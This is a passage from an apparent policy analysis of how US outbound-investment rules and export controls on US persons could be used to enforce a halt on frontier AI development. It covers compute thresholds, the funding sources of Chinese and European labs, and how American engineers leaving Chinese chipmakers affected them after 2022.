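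In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the training after the main stage, and calls the figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors can watch every computer cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If a frontier model takes less compute than expected, inspectors have more clusters to watch. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

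The disclosure is less damaging to the outbound rule because the rule's ban starts at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the act's definition, but an American still couldn't invest in a Chinese company that trained such a model.

### What is hard to count

The 6ND formula suits pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a current model's skill comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Most attempts are useful only for comparison, but generating each one still takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

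It is unclear whether generating those attempts counts as "training" under the rule, and the answer could decide whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations. If DeepSeek used 9.4 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, generating about 6 trillion tokens of attempts would bring the total to 10^25. A lab that wanted American investment would have a strong incentive to leave the attempts out of its count.

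A similar question is how much of the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, should count toward a model's total. Producing the text can take a great deal of compute, but the lab may do it months earlier, for several models at once, or buy the text from someone else. Counting all of that compute toward one model would overstate its total, but ignoring it would give labs a reason to move work out of the training run.

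Distillation can do more to keep a developer under a computing threshold. The developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. A student with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just under the reporting threshold, even if the teacher took 10^26. This helps a start-up that learns from somebody else's model, but not a Chinese lab that trained the teacher itself, because the teacher would already put the lab under the ban.

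### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many start-ups never train a large model of their own but fine-tune one that another company has published, which means training it a little further for a particular job. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/45 of the reporting threshold.

An American has to report an investment in that start-up only if DeepSeek's compute counts along with the start-up's own, which brings the total to 3.3 × 10^24. Counting both fits the text better, because the compute test measures the computing power used to train the system, regardless of who supplied it. The rule also defines "develop" to include "substantive modification", which probably covers serious fine-tuning.

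That reading could cover even companies that don't modify a model at all, because the definition in US Treasury's *AI system* (2024) includes any application that runs "in whole or in part" on a model. Read literally, the rule could forbid an American to invest in a Chinese travel-booking app because the app sends its customers' questions to a chatbot that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Treasury probably wouldn't apply the rule this way, since the app's maker trained nothing. But the text doesn't clearly distinguish that maker from a company that turns someone else's model into a powerful agent, as Manus did.

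The October proposal would cover every Chinese AI developer, but that approach wouldn't work well for a halt that included friendly countries. A ban on investing in any AI developer would cut American funds off from a large share of Europe's software start-ups, most of which have no prospect of training a frontier model.

### Other possible triggers

A rule that had to single out frontier labs could use a measure other than training compute, but the measure would have to be simple enough for investors to apply themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the outbound program has no case-by-case review, unlike the U.S. system for screening inbound foreign investment.

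One option is to set the limit on a company's total compute over a year. This would include reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments, and a company couldn't get under the limit by splitting one training run into several. The limit would have to be much higher than 10^25 operations, though. A company with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, and it might be using all those chips to answer customers' questions.

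Regulators would therefore need to know what the chips were being used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that each company log all its computing work so that auditors can separate research into stronger models from everything else. They say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face heavy pressure to cheat, but they think stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

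An error of 6% would be good enough for most purposes, but achieving it requires auditors to have access to the company's records. Treasury has no right to inspect a lab in Beijing or Paris. An American fund could demand an audit before investing, and a lab that badly wanted the money might agree, but an engineer considering a job there would not have that leverage.

A limit on measured capability has the strongest case in principle, because a halt is meant to restrict capability. It wouldn't weaken as methods improved, and it would treat a distilled model the same as one trained from scratch. Anyone can test a model that a lab publishes.

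A measure that works as a legal test is hard to find. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Labs measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do once training is finished.

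Broader measures are more open to dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it meets if its overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the fall of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which had deep access to the company, and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it. If well-informed people can disagree about a lab that gave investigators this much access, an investor has little hope of judging a lab that hasn't.

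A capability test would also come too late to stop the investment that pays for a new model, because investors put money in before the lab trains it, when there is nothing to test. The test could stop later funding, but the model would already exist.

A rule that names the labs it covers is the easiest to follow, because an investor or a job-seeker only has to look up the lab. Officials can also base the list on intelligence that they couldn't share with the public. The United States already keeps such lists for other purposes. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) counts nearly 200 entities on the June 2026 version of the Pentagon's 1260H list. The October proposal would use that list to ban some deals that would otherwise only have to be reported.

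Companies fight to get off such lists. The phone maker Xiaomi sued in January 2021 over its inclusion on an earlier Pentagon list, and the government agreed that May to remove the company. Listing a lab in an allied country would also publicly accuse that country, whereas a computing threshold applies to everyone without naming anyone.

Even so, a list is probably the best of these options for a halt, because the people who have to obey it can tell what it covers. Its worst weakness is delay, since engineers who leave a listed lab can start another under a new name, and Americans could fund or join the new lab until officials listed it too. A computing threshold could cover new labs in the meantime if Treasury kept lowering it as training became more efficient.

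## How much foreign AI labs depend on American investors

Even a rule that targets the right labs will slow them only if they can't replace the American money they lose. China's leading labs now raise nearly all their money at home, and the Chinese government has reportedly told some of them to refuse American investment. American money matters more to young European labs, but the US rules cover them only if they have Chinese ties.

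### American investment in China before the rule

In February 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a count of American investments in Chinese AI companies. It found 2,299 deals between 2015 and 2021 in Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. A total of 167 American investors took part in 401 of those deals, or 17%.

Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised over the period. Americans supplied only part of that money. If an American fund put $10 million into a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million, and CSET didn't know how much each investor had put into each round. The South China Morning Post pointed this out, but Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* described the full $40 billion as money from American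 investors.

*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, reports a similar total of $40.29 billion across 760 deals from 2015 to 2023. If both counts had used the same method, the 359 extra deals would have been worth about $90 million altogether, or $250,000 each. That is implausibly little, so the two counts probably measured the money differently.

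Deal data can also miss American money, because when an American pension fund invests through a Chinese venture firm, a database usually lists only the venture firm. Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reports that much of the venture capital behind Chinese technology companies over the past two decades came from American pensions and endowments.

Most of the fall in American venture investment in China came before the outbound rule took effect in January 2025. Across all industries, the value of funding rounds in mainland China that included an American venture investor fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, and the number of rounds fell from 216 to 116, according to S&P Global (2024). Some investors may have been anticipating the rule, which Biden ordered in August 2023.

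Other investors were retreating too. The total value of Chinese AI venture deals fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a report for the data company PitchBook (Tng and George, 2026). China's venture market shrank again in 2024, and two other PitchBook analysts blamed both a weak economy and tension with Washington (Fortune, 2025).

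American investors supplied less than $140 million of the $6.9 billion in venture funding that Chinese technology companies raised in the first quarter of 2025, or under 2%, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). The US outbound investment rule was only weeks old and covered three sectors, so it can't explain much of a decline that had begun years earlier.

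PitchBook's figures on all foreign investors don't show a fall after the rule began either. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak between 2018 and 2021. Tng and George report that this share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and rose to 7.1% in 2025, the rule's first year. It jumped to 21.6% in the first months of 2026, but foreigners joined only 2.9% of the deals, so one or two very large rounds could account for the increase. The figures include the full value of any round a foreign investor joined and don't separate Americans from other foreigners.

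### Who funds China's leading labs

For almost three years, DeepSeek relied on funding from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he also founded. In June 2026 it closed its first outside round, worth more than $7 billion. Liang put in a controlling share, and the top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Data on private deals can be wrong, and PitchBook's listing of a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025 conflicts with that account.

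A second round followed in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* used company registration records to identify the investors. Tencent affiliates and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, and China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities supplied about 7.7% each. The investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. At the company's value of about $91.7 billion, that implies they paid nearly $16 billion. Yicai names no American firm among them. Some of the Chinese venture firms on the list may have American limited partners, but the records don't show who backs those firms.

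Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has a longer history with venture capital. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). HSG was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia until the two separated. In May 2026 Moonshot raised over $2 billion more from investors including the delivery company Meituan, China Mobile and the Chinese private equity firm CPE.

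Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and its rival MiniMax have turned to the stock market, listing in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Zhipu raised $559 million and MiniMax $619 million, according to PitchBook. Zhipu was worth about $6.6 billion when it listed and about $66 billion by September. At the September price, selling new shares worth 5% of the company could raise $3.3 billion, about six times what Zhipu raised in the listing.

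Once trading began, Americans could buy both companies' shares under the exception for public securities. It is less clear whether they could buy in the offerings themselves, because investors commit to buying before the shares start trading. The Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, but that list restricts exports to a company, not investment in it.

The exception matters more now that leading labs are going public. Strong demand for Zhipu's shares pushes up their price, which lets the company raise more money from each new share it sells. A lab that keeps selling new shares could benefit a good deal from American buyers who never deal with it directly.

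Alibaba needs venture investors least, because its shopping and cloud businesses can fund its Qwen models. Its shares have traded in New York since 2014, so American funds already own part of the company, which also invests in Moonshot.

### Beijing's own limits on American money

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had told several technology companies to reject American capital unless the government approved it. The companies included the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, shouldn't approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

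Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies responded to its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*. But the companies have since behaved as if Beijing wants foreign money out. Li (2026), in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings*, describes Chinese companies dismantling the offshore holding structures through which they had raised money abroad. StepFun was already doing so in April. Moonshot had to move its offshore legal home to China before filing for its Hong Kong listing, according to China Money Network. Investments like the convertible note in a Cayman company may therefore become rare among the leading labs, whatever Treasury decides.

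The cause, according to Bloomberg's sources, was Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in the company in April 2025, which prompted a Treasury investigation. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion that December. Washington worried that American money was helping a Chinese company, while Beijing worried that the deal had given Americans a Chinese company's technology.

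Moonshot then raised money easily without American help. In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and closed a $3.5 billion round, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The timing was unusually good because the company had just released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models. A weaker lab might have had more trouble raising money without American investors.

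American companies could still pay Moonshot as business partners. By September, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host its model. The outbound program wouldn't cover an ordinary hosting contract, even if it brought Moonshot more money than a venture fund would.

### Labs outside China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the October 2026 proposal as a way to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). American funds have helped build the best-known AI lab in France, which isn't an adversary.

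Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, raised about €2.8 billion in its first four major rounds. American venture firms led the first three:

| Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |

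American investors also joined Mistral's fourth round, so CSET's method would count all €2.8 billion the company had raised as money from rounds with American participation. But ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, contributed €1.3 billion, or about 47% of the total. The remaining 53% included money from other European investors, so the American share was smaller than that.

Mistral probably depended on American investors most at the start. When Lightspeed led its first round, it was a few weeks old and had no product. By 2025 it had customers and a reputation, and a Dutch manufacturer was willing to invest more than all the earlier rounds had raised combined. A ban on American investment would have been a much bigger problem for Mistral in 2023 than in 2025.

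Google DeepMind depends even more on American capital. It is based in London, but the American company Alphabet owns all of it and provides its money. A halt law that restricted only venture investments would not affect this funding. The law would also have to cover money that an American company moves to its own foreign subsidiary.

The Emirati developers, by contrast, have state backing. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and does not need American investors. The AI company G42 took $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024. Abu Dhabi could easily have provided that sum itself, but the deal also brought G42 closer to Microsoft's cloud business and improved its standing with the US government, which controls its access to American chips.

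American money therefore matters much more to AI labs in Europe than in the Gulf, though no current rule applies in either place. The amounts at stake in Europe are large compared with what local investors usually provide. American investors supplied about 56% of the venture capital invested in AI worldwide in 2025, and British investors came second with 9% (OECD, 2026). The American share may include investments in the United States, so it doesn't measure how much foreign labs depend on American investors. But a European founder turned away by American funds would have far fewer large investors to approach.

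### What investors bring besides cash

Treasury's case for the outbound program depends partly on the help investors give companies. CSET made the same argument in a 2023 study, stressing mentoring, name recognition and introductions. It found that 91% of the American deals in China came at the venture stage, when a company is most likely to need that help. But CSET only counted deals and didn't test whether the help made companies more successful.

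By its figures, the rounds that Americans joined averaged about $100 million, against roughly $37 million for the rest. An American investor's name may have drawn in other investors. American funds may also have picked companies that were already doing well, or preferred big rounds.

In a 2016 study of American start-ups, Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend examined what happened when a new airline route made it quicker for venture investors to visit companies they had already funded. The companies became more innovative and more likely to go public or find a buyer. The investors had chosen the companies before the route opened, so the improvement probably came from their closer involvement rather than from choosing better companies. It is uncertain how far this applies to a frontier lab, which may have thousands of applicants for every job.

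An American company agreed to buy Manus about eight months after Benchmark, an American investor, invested in it. Benchmark's help may have helped bring about the agreement, but Manus also had more than $100 million in annualized revenue by then, which would have interested buyers whoever its investors were.

DeepSeek is evidence that a lab can succeed without introductions from investors. It built R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, before it had any outside investors. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University, so he had contact with American researchers before the company existed. Help from American investors is probably most valuable to an unknown team, and denying it to an established lab would have little effect.

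### Could other investors replace Americans?

Treasury had no estimate of how often other investors would replace Americans, but in China they seem to have done so quickly. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, more than twice the value of all Chinese AI venture deals in 2025.

The Chinese state supplied some of the replacement money. Fortune (2026) describes the large rounds for companies such as Moonshot and StepFun as bets on national champions by government entities and state-backed corporations. PitchBook counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year involving government-linked investors before 2018, and more than 140 in 2025. These investors may accept lower profits than a California fund would, because they also want China to have its own AI industry.

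Gulf investors could replace American investors in labs elsewhere. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over a trillion dollars, and Gulf investors have already put money into Chinese AI. In 2024, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, joined a funding round of about $400 million for the Chinese lab Zhipu. If American investors had to sell their shares in a Paris lab, a Gulf fund could buy the shares and pay for the next training run. The lab might have to accept a powerful new shareholder, but it would keep operating.

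European investors could also replace American ones, since the European Union has no equivalent of the American ban. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021, to find out whether those deals posed a risk. The Commission asked for a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026. The recommendation isn't binding and blocked no deals. It also covers only investments outside the EU, so it gives governments no reason to stop a German fund from replacing an American one as an investor in a Paris lab.

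The main counterargument is that frontier AI has become too expensive for most other investors. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $65 billion and $30 billion in separate rounds, and xAI $20 billion, according to Funds Society. OpenAI's round was nearly eight times the size of DeepSeek's second, which was a record for a Chinese AI company. Even after its successful summer, Moonshot was considering listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, partly because it needed cash (Ruberry, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*).

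This reply is strongest for a lab that wants to lead, because staying close behind costs much less. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with a small fraction of what OpenAI raised in 2026, and a Gulf fund or a large European manufacturer could afford a project of that size. During a halt, the American labs would stop, so a lab that had been slightly behind them would become one of the leaders without spending more.

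A halt would also change how much American money was available to foreign labs. The four American rounds raised $237 billion in five months. If investors moved 5% of that abroad, foreign labs would receive about $12 billion, nearly four times what Mistral raised in its first four rounds. Current investment figures can't show this effect because they come from a period when the best American labs could still spend the money. The strongest reason to extend the outbound rules to friendly countries would be to keep this new money from labs there, since many of those labs could survive losing the American money they already have.

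Such an extension would still not cover foreigners who now invest in American labs. SoftBank of Japan and Abu Dhabi's MGX have both invested in OpenAI. If a halt left OpenAI unable to train its next model, either firm could invest in a lab in Paris instead, and the outbound program would usually not apply to the deal.

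## Current limits on what US persons may do for foreign advanced computing

Since the outbound program doesn't cover ordinary jobs, the main US limit on Americans who work for foreign AI labs is section 744.6 of the EAR. It bars them from helping with weapons of mass destruction or with the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries. In 2022 BIS used the same section to stop Americans from helping China make advanced chips. The effect on Chinese chipmakers is some of the best evidence on whether withdrawing American expertise slows a foreign industry.

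### Where the authority comes from

The Commerce Department first restricted Americans' help with foreign weapons programs in 1991, and a 1994 executive order directed it to continue, according to *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave these limits a statutory basis and let BIS extend them to help for foreign military-intelligence services, which BIS did in January 2021 with its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

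Congress widened the power again in December 2022, to cover Americans' activities relating to specific "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The act also lists nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, and foreign maritime nuclear projects. AI and computing aren't on the list, so BIS can use this power to restrict an American's work on a foreign AI model only if it connects the work to something on the list.

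### The five restricted activities

Section 744.6 covers less than the statute allows. According to the online federal code, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a US person needs a license to support any of these:

| Activity | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country except a list of allies, which includes France |
| Missiles | Listed countries, including China |
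| Chemical or biological weapons | Everywhere |
| Whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients | Countries outside the Australia Group, an export-control club |
| Military intelligence | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few others, such as Iran |

The military-intelligence category covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces, such as the intelligence bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department. It excludes the rest of the Chinese military and China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security. An American who helps a foreign military with weapons may need a license from the State Department instead, and section 744.6 does not apply where another department already requires a license.

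### How support can cover an engineer with no US technology

Most export controls apply to an item, such as a chip, a program or a technical document, because it came from the United States, contains American parts or was made with American technology. Section 744.6 instead applies to US persons, so it can cover work that involves no such item.

The eCFR text defines "support" as any of four things:

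- shipping an item from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will go to a restricted use;
- transferring an item within a foreign country with the same knowledge;
- facilitating either of those;
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit a restricted use or user.

It would be illegal for an American programmer in Beijing to take a job, without a license, at a company that writes image-recognition software for the Joint Staff's intelligence bureau. This is true even if the company's computers and code are entirely Chinese and the programmer brings only skills and knowledge. The first three kinds of support don't apply because the programmer ships nothing. The fourth does, because the programmer knows the job benefits a military-intelligence user in China.

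The fourth kind of support includes work that merely "may assist or benefit" the restricted user, so BIS wouldn't have to prove that the software improved. The listed examples include financing, so an American who pays for the work could also break the rule.

The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. The EAR treat knowledge much as the outbound program does, so awareness of a high probability is enough. If the programmer saw military satellite photographs in the training data, refusing to ask who the customer was wouldn't avoid the rule. But if the company had convincingly described the customer as a farm-mapping agency, the programmer probably wouldn't have broken the rule.

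BIS can settle the question of knowledge by telling someone that an activity needs a license. It can notify one person, even by telephone if written notice follows within two working days, or every US person at once by publishing a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

The programmer could apply for a license but would be unlikely to get one. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial, and it refuses applications to support weapons of mass destruction if the help would make a material contribution. The maximum penalties for working without a license are almost the same as those under the outbound program.

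### The October 2022 rule on chip production

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a large set of controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as a response to national security concerns. One part, a notice to all US persons under section 744.6, took effect on 12 October 2022.

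Under the notice, Americans needed a license to ship items to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, to help others ship them, or to service equipment there. The requirement applied even if the items had no connection to the United States. Covered plants included those making flash memory with 128 or more layers and those making processors at roughly the 14-to-16-nanometer generation or better.

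Chip production isn't one of the five restricted activities, but BIS reasoned that helping with it "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, since advanced chips go into the supercomputers that weapons designers use. An American repairing a machine at a memory-chip plant therefore needed a license under a power meant for weapons programs, even if no one at the plant had dealt with a weapons designer.

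Companies at first had to guess how far the notice went. BIS soon published guidance that narrowed it, and wrote the guidance into the regulation a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* says the 2023 changes were meant to keep US companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking while "avoiding unintended impacts". The limits now cover people who authorize a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, but not those who only arrange transport or prepare the financial documents.

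These limits are narrower than the ones on military intelligence because they leave out the general ban on "any contract, service, or employment". An American at an advanced Shanghai plant who studies why too many chips fail may be doing none of the three restricted things. The same person needs a license to repair a machine. Giving the plant a written production recipe might also require one, because the EAR treat technology as an item.

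The 2023 changes also exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a company based in China or another country under an arms embargo owns most of the employer. An American employed by the Dutch equipment maker ASML can service a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese plant without a license under this part of the rule, but an American employed by the plant can't. The exemption applies only to individuals, so an American equipment company, which is also a US person, can't use it to take on the work.

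The Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment by then, which made the exemption less risky. BIS could leave the regulation of ASML to the Dutch government. If France hadn't joined a halt, BIS would have no such partner there, and the same exemption would let Americans keep working for a Paris lab.

### What happened when Americans withdrew

The rule's first effects came within days. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and had paused installing new machines. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule meant. The order also covered foreigners working in the United States, because they too counted as US persons.

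Chinese companies also cut back their use of American staff. Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, reportedly told its American engineers to stop working on new machines, and YMTC reportedly asked Americans in important technical jobs to leave. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who reportedly held an American passport, stepped down around the same time, though the rule may not have been the reason.

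The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. Many had been born in China, built careers in Silicon Valley and then returned. Not all of them left their posts. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, stayed and gave up his US citizenship, as the company's annual report showed in 2025.

Some companies clearly overreacted. Under guidance that BIS published later, an American executive who never approved a shipment or worked on a machine faced much less legal risk than the first reports suggested. But the penalties were severe and the rule was unclear, so companies had good reason to be careful. For a few weeks, the notice probably kept more Americans from working than its text required. A halt order could have a similar effect on engineers abroad, at least until their lawyers had read it.

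### Did production slow?

YMTC is the clearest case of disruption. It lost its suppliers' engineers in October 2022, and in December Commerce put it on the Entity List, which cut off most American goods. It reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff early in 2023 and delayed its expansion. But it recovered, and in early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new generation of its flash memory and found that it stored data about as densely as any on the market.

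China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, also kept advancing. In 2023 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a 7-nanometer process, well beyond the level at which the US limits began. SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometer chip before October 2022, so it may have learned the process with American help. But the controls didn't stop it from following that chip with a more complex one that it could sell in large numbers.

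These results measure the whole package of controls. The effect of losing American staff is difficult to separate from the effect of losing American equipment because BIS imposed both restrictions within a week.

The two losses were closely connected at YMTC, so missing people alone can't explain its troubles. A new machine is of little use until someone installs and tunes it, and the people who knew how to do that worked for the company that built it. They also brought spare parts and technical data, which the equipment controls restricted separately. If YMTC had replaced an American engineer with a German one, the German still couldn't have supplied the American parts.

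China's equipment makers offer a better comparison, since the two kinds of controls affected them in opposite ways. The limits on US persons put them at risk of losing their American engineers and executives, while the equipment controls removed their American competitors from part of the Chinese market. Naura's revenue rose from about 15 billion yuan in 2022 to 30 billion in 2024, and AMEC's rose from about 4.7 billion to 9.1 billion. Losing some Americans evidently didn't cripple either company, though both might have built better machines if the Americans had stayed.

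Equipment seems to explain most of the lasting limits. ASML's most advanced machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. SMIC therefore has to expose each wafer several times with older machines to draw the finest patterns, which raises its costs and ruins more chips. It had this problem before October 2022, and hiring more American engineers wouldn't have solved it. Chinese factories also bought as much foreign equipment as they still legally could. China's imports of chipmaking machines rose by about 14% in 2023, to nearly $40 billion, which makes any slowdown from lost staff even harder to see in the output figures.

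China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine is the best evidence that people's expertise matters. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former engineers from the Dutch company ASML had finished a prototype in Shenzhen, which could generate the light but hadn't yet produced working chips. Their expertise apparently moved the project forward faster than many outsiders had expected. The limits on US persons would have done little to prevent this, because much of the knowledge came from former ASML employees who weren't necessarily American.

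The loss of American workers seems to have disrupted a few companies sharply but briefly, while the loss of equipment did more lasting harm. This conclusion is tentative because nobody can observe how Chinese chipmakers would have done under only one of the two controls.

It also may not carry over well to AI. A chip plant relies on visiting engineers from the companies that build its machines, but an AI lab's own employees do most of the work of training a model. A rule aimed at people who ship and repair things would barely affect such a lab unless it also covered employment, as the military-intelligence limits do.

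### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicitly applied section 744.6 to AI training. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) states that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

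The statement lists three activities that may need a license. Two involve supplying advanced chips, or changing what they are used for, when the chips will train models for companies based in those countries. The third is support by a US person, including any "contract, service, or employment", when that person knows the support will be used for, or may assist, training a model for one of those companies.

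The sentence that introduces the list requires, for all three items, that the person know the model "will be used for" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without that requirement, the third item would cover almost every American engineer at a Chinese lab. An American who trains a shopping assistant for Alibaba, for example, fits the third item's description but does not meet the knowledge requirement.

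The difference matters because general-purpose models have many users. A Beijing lab might release a chatbot that the Joint Staff's intelligence bureau later downloads. An American who helped train it would probably have broken no rule if they had no particular reason to expect that user. If the lab had already signed a contract with the bureau and the American knew, their work would need a license, even if the model's other million users were students.

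The statement explained how BIS would apply section 744.6, which the agency last amended in January 2025, but didn't change the rule's text. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes it as communicating the agency's enforcement posture. The statement refers to more countries than the regulation's military-intelligence limits cover, but guidance can't add a country to a regulation.

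Even so, the statement makes ignorance a weaker defense. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* explains that knowledge here includes "reason to know", and that the limits can apply even when no item on the Commerce Department's control list is involved. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats the statement as notice that support for training could have military-intelligence or weapons uses. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that BIS might in some cases attribute knowledge to cloud companies because the statement alerted them to the risk.

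An engineer could face the same argument. Someone who joined a Chinese lab after May 2025 and then saw signs of a military customer would have trouble claiming they had never considered the possibility. But a general warning that Chinese models might have military uses doesn't prove that an engineer knew about a particular customer. BIS would still need evidence about the lab and what the engineer had seen there.

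Under the statement, BIS may also put a foreign party on the Entity List if it trains models for companies in the embargoed countries and those models "could support" weapons or military intelligence, even if the party hasn't violated the EAR. A listing wouldn't by itself bar Americans from working for that party.

### The wider limits that BIS proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already proposed much broader limits on US persons in July 2024, using authority that Congress added in 2022. Its proposal would have replaced the narrow military-intelligence category with three larger ones, covering foreign armed forces, military production and intelligence agencies in general. A companion proposal covered police and other security services, which National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Expanded Export Controls* calls "foreign-security end users".

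For AI, the main effect would have been on labs with government customers. Suppose a Beijing lab sells the Chinese army a model for planning truck maintenance. Section 744.6 doesn't stop an American from working on that model, since truck maintenance isn't military intelligence. Under the proposal, the American would have needed a license. They could also have needed one to work on a general model that the lab also sold to the army, because support includes employment that "may assist or benefit" a restricted user. Large Chinese technology companies often have some government business, so their American employees would have had to learn a lot about their employers' customers.

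BIS proposed some exceptions. Purely administrative work and some work for the US government wouldn't have counted as support, and shipping companies could have continued their routine business. BIS also stated that the limits on US persons didn't apply to activities involving published information or fundamental research. An American could have posted a new training method online even if a Chinese army laboratory might read it.

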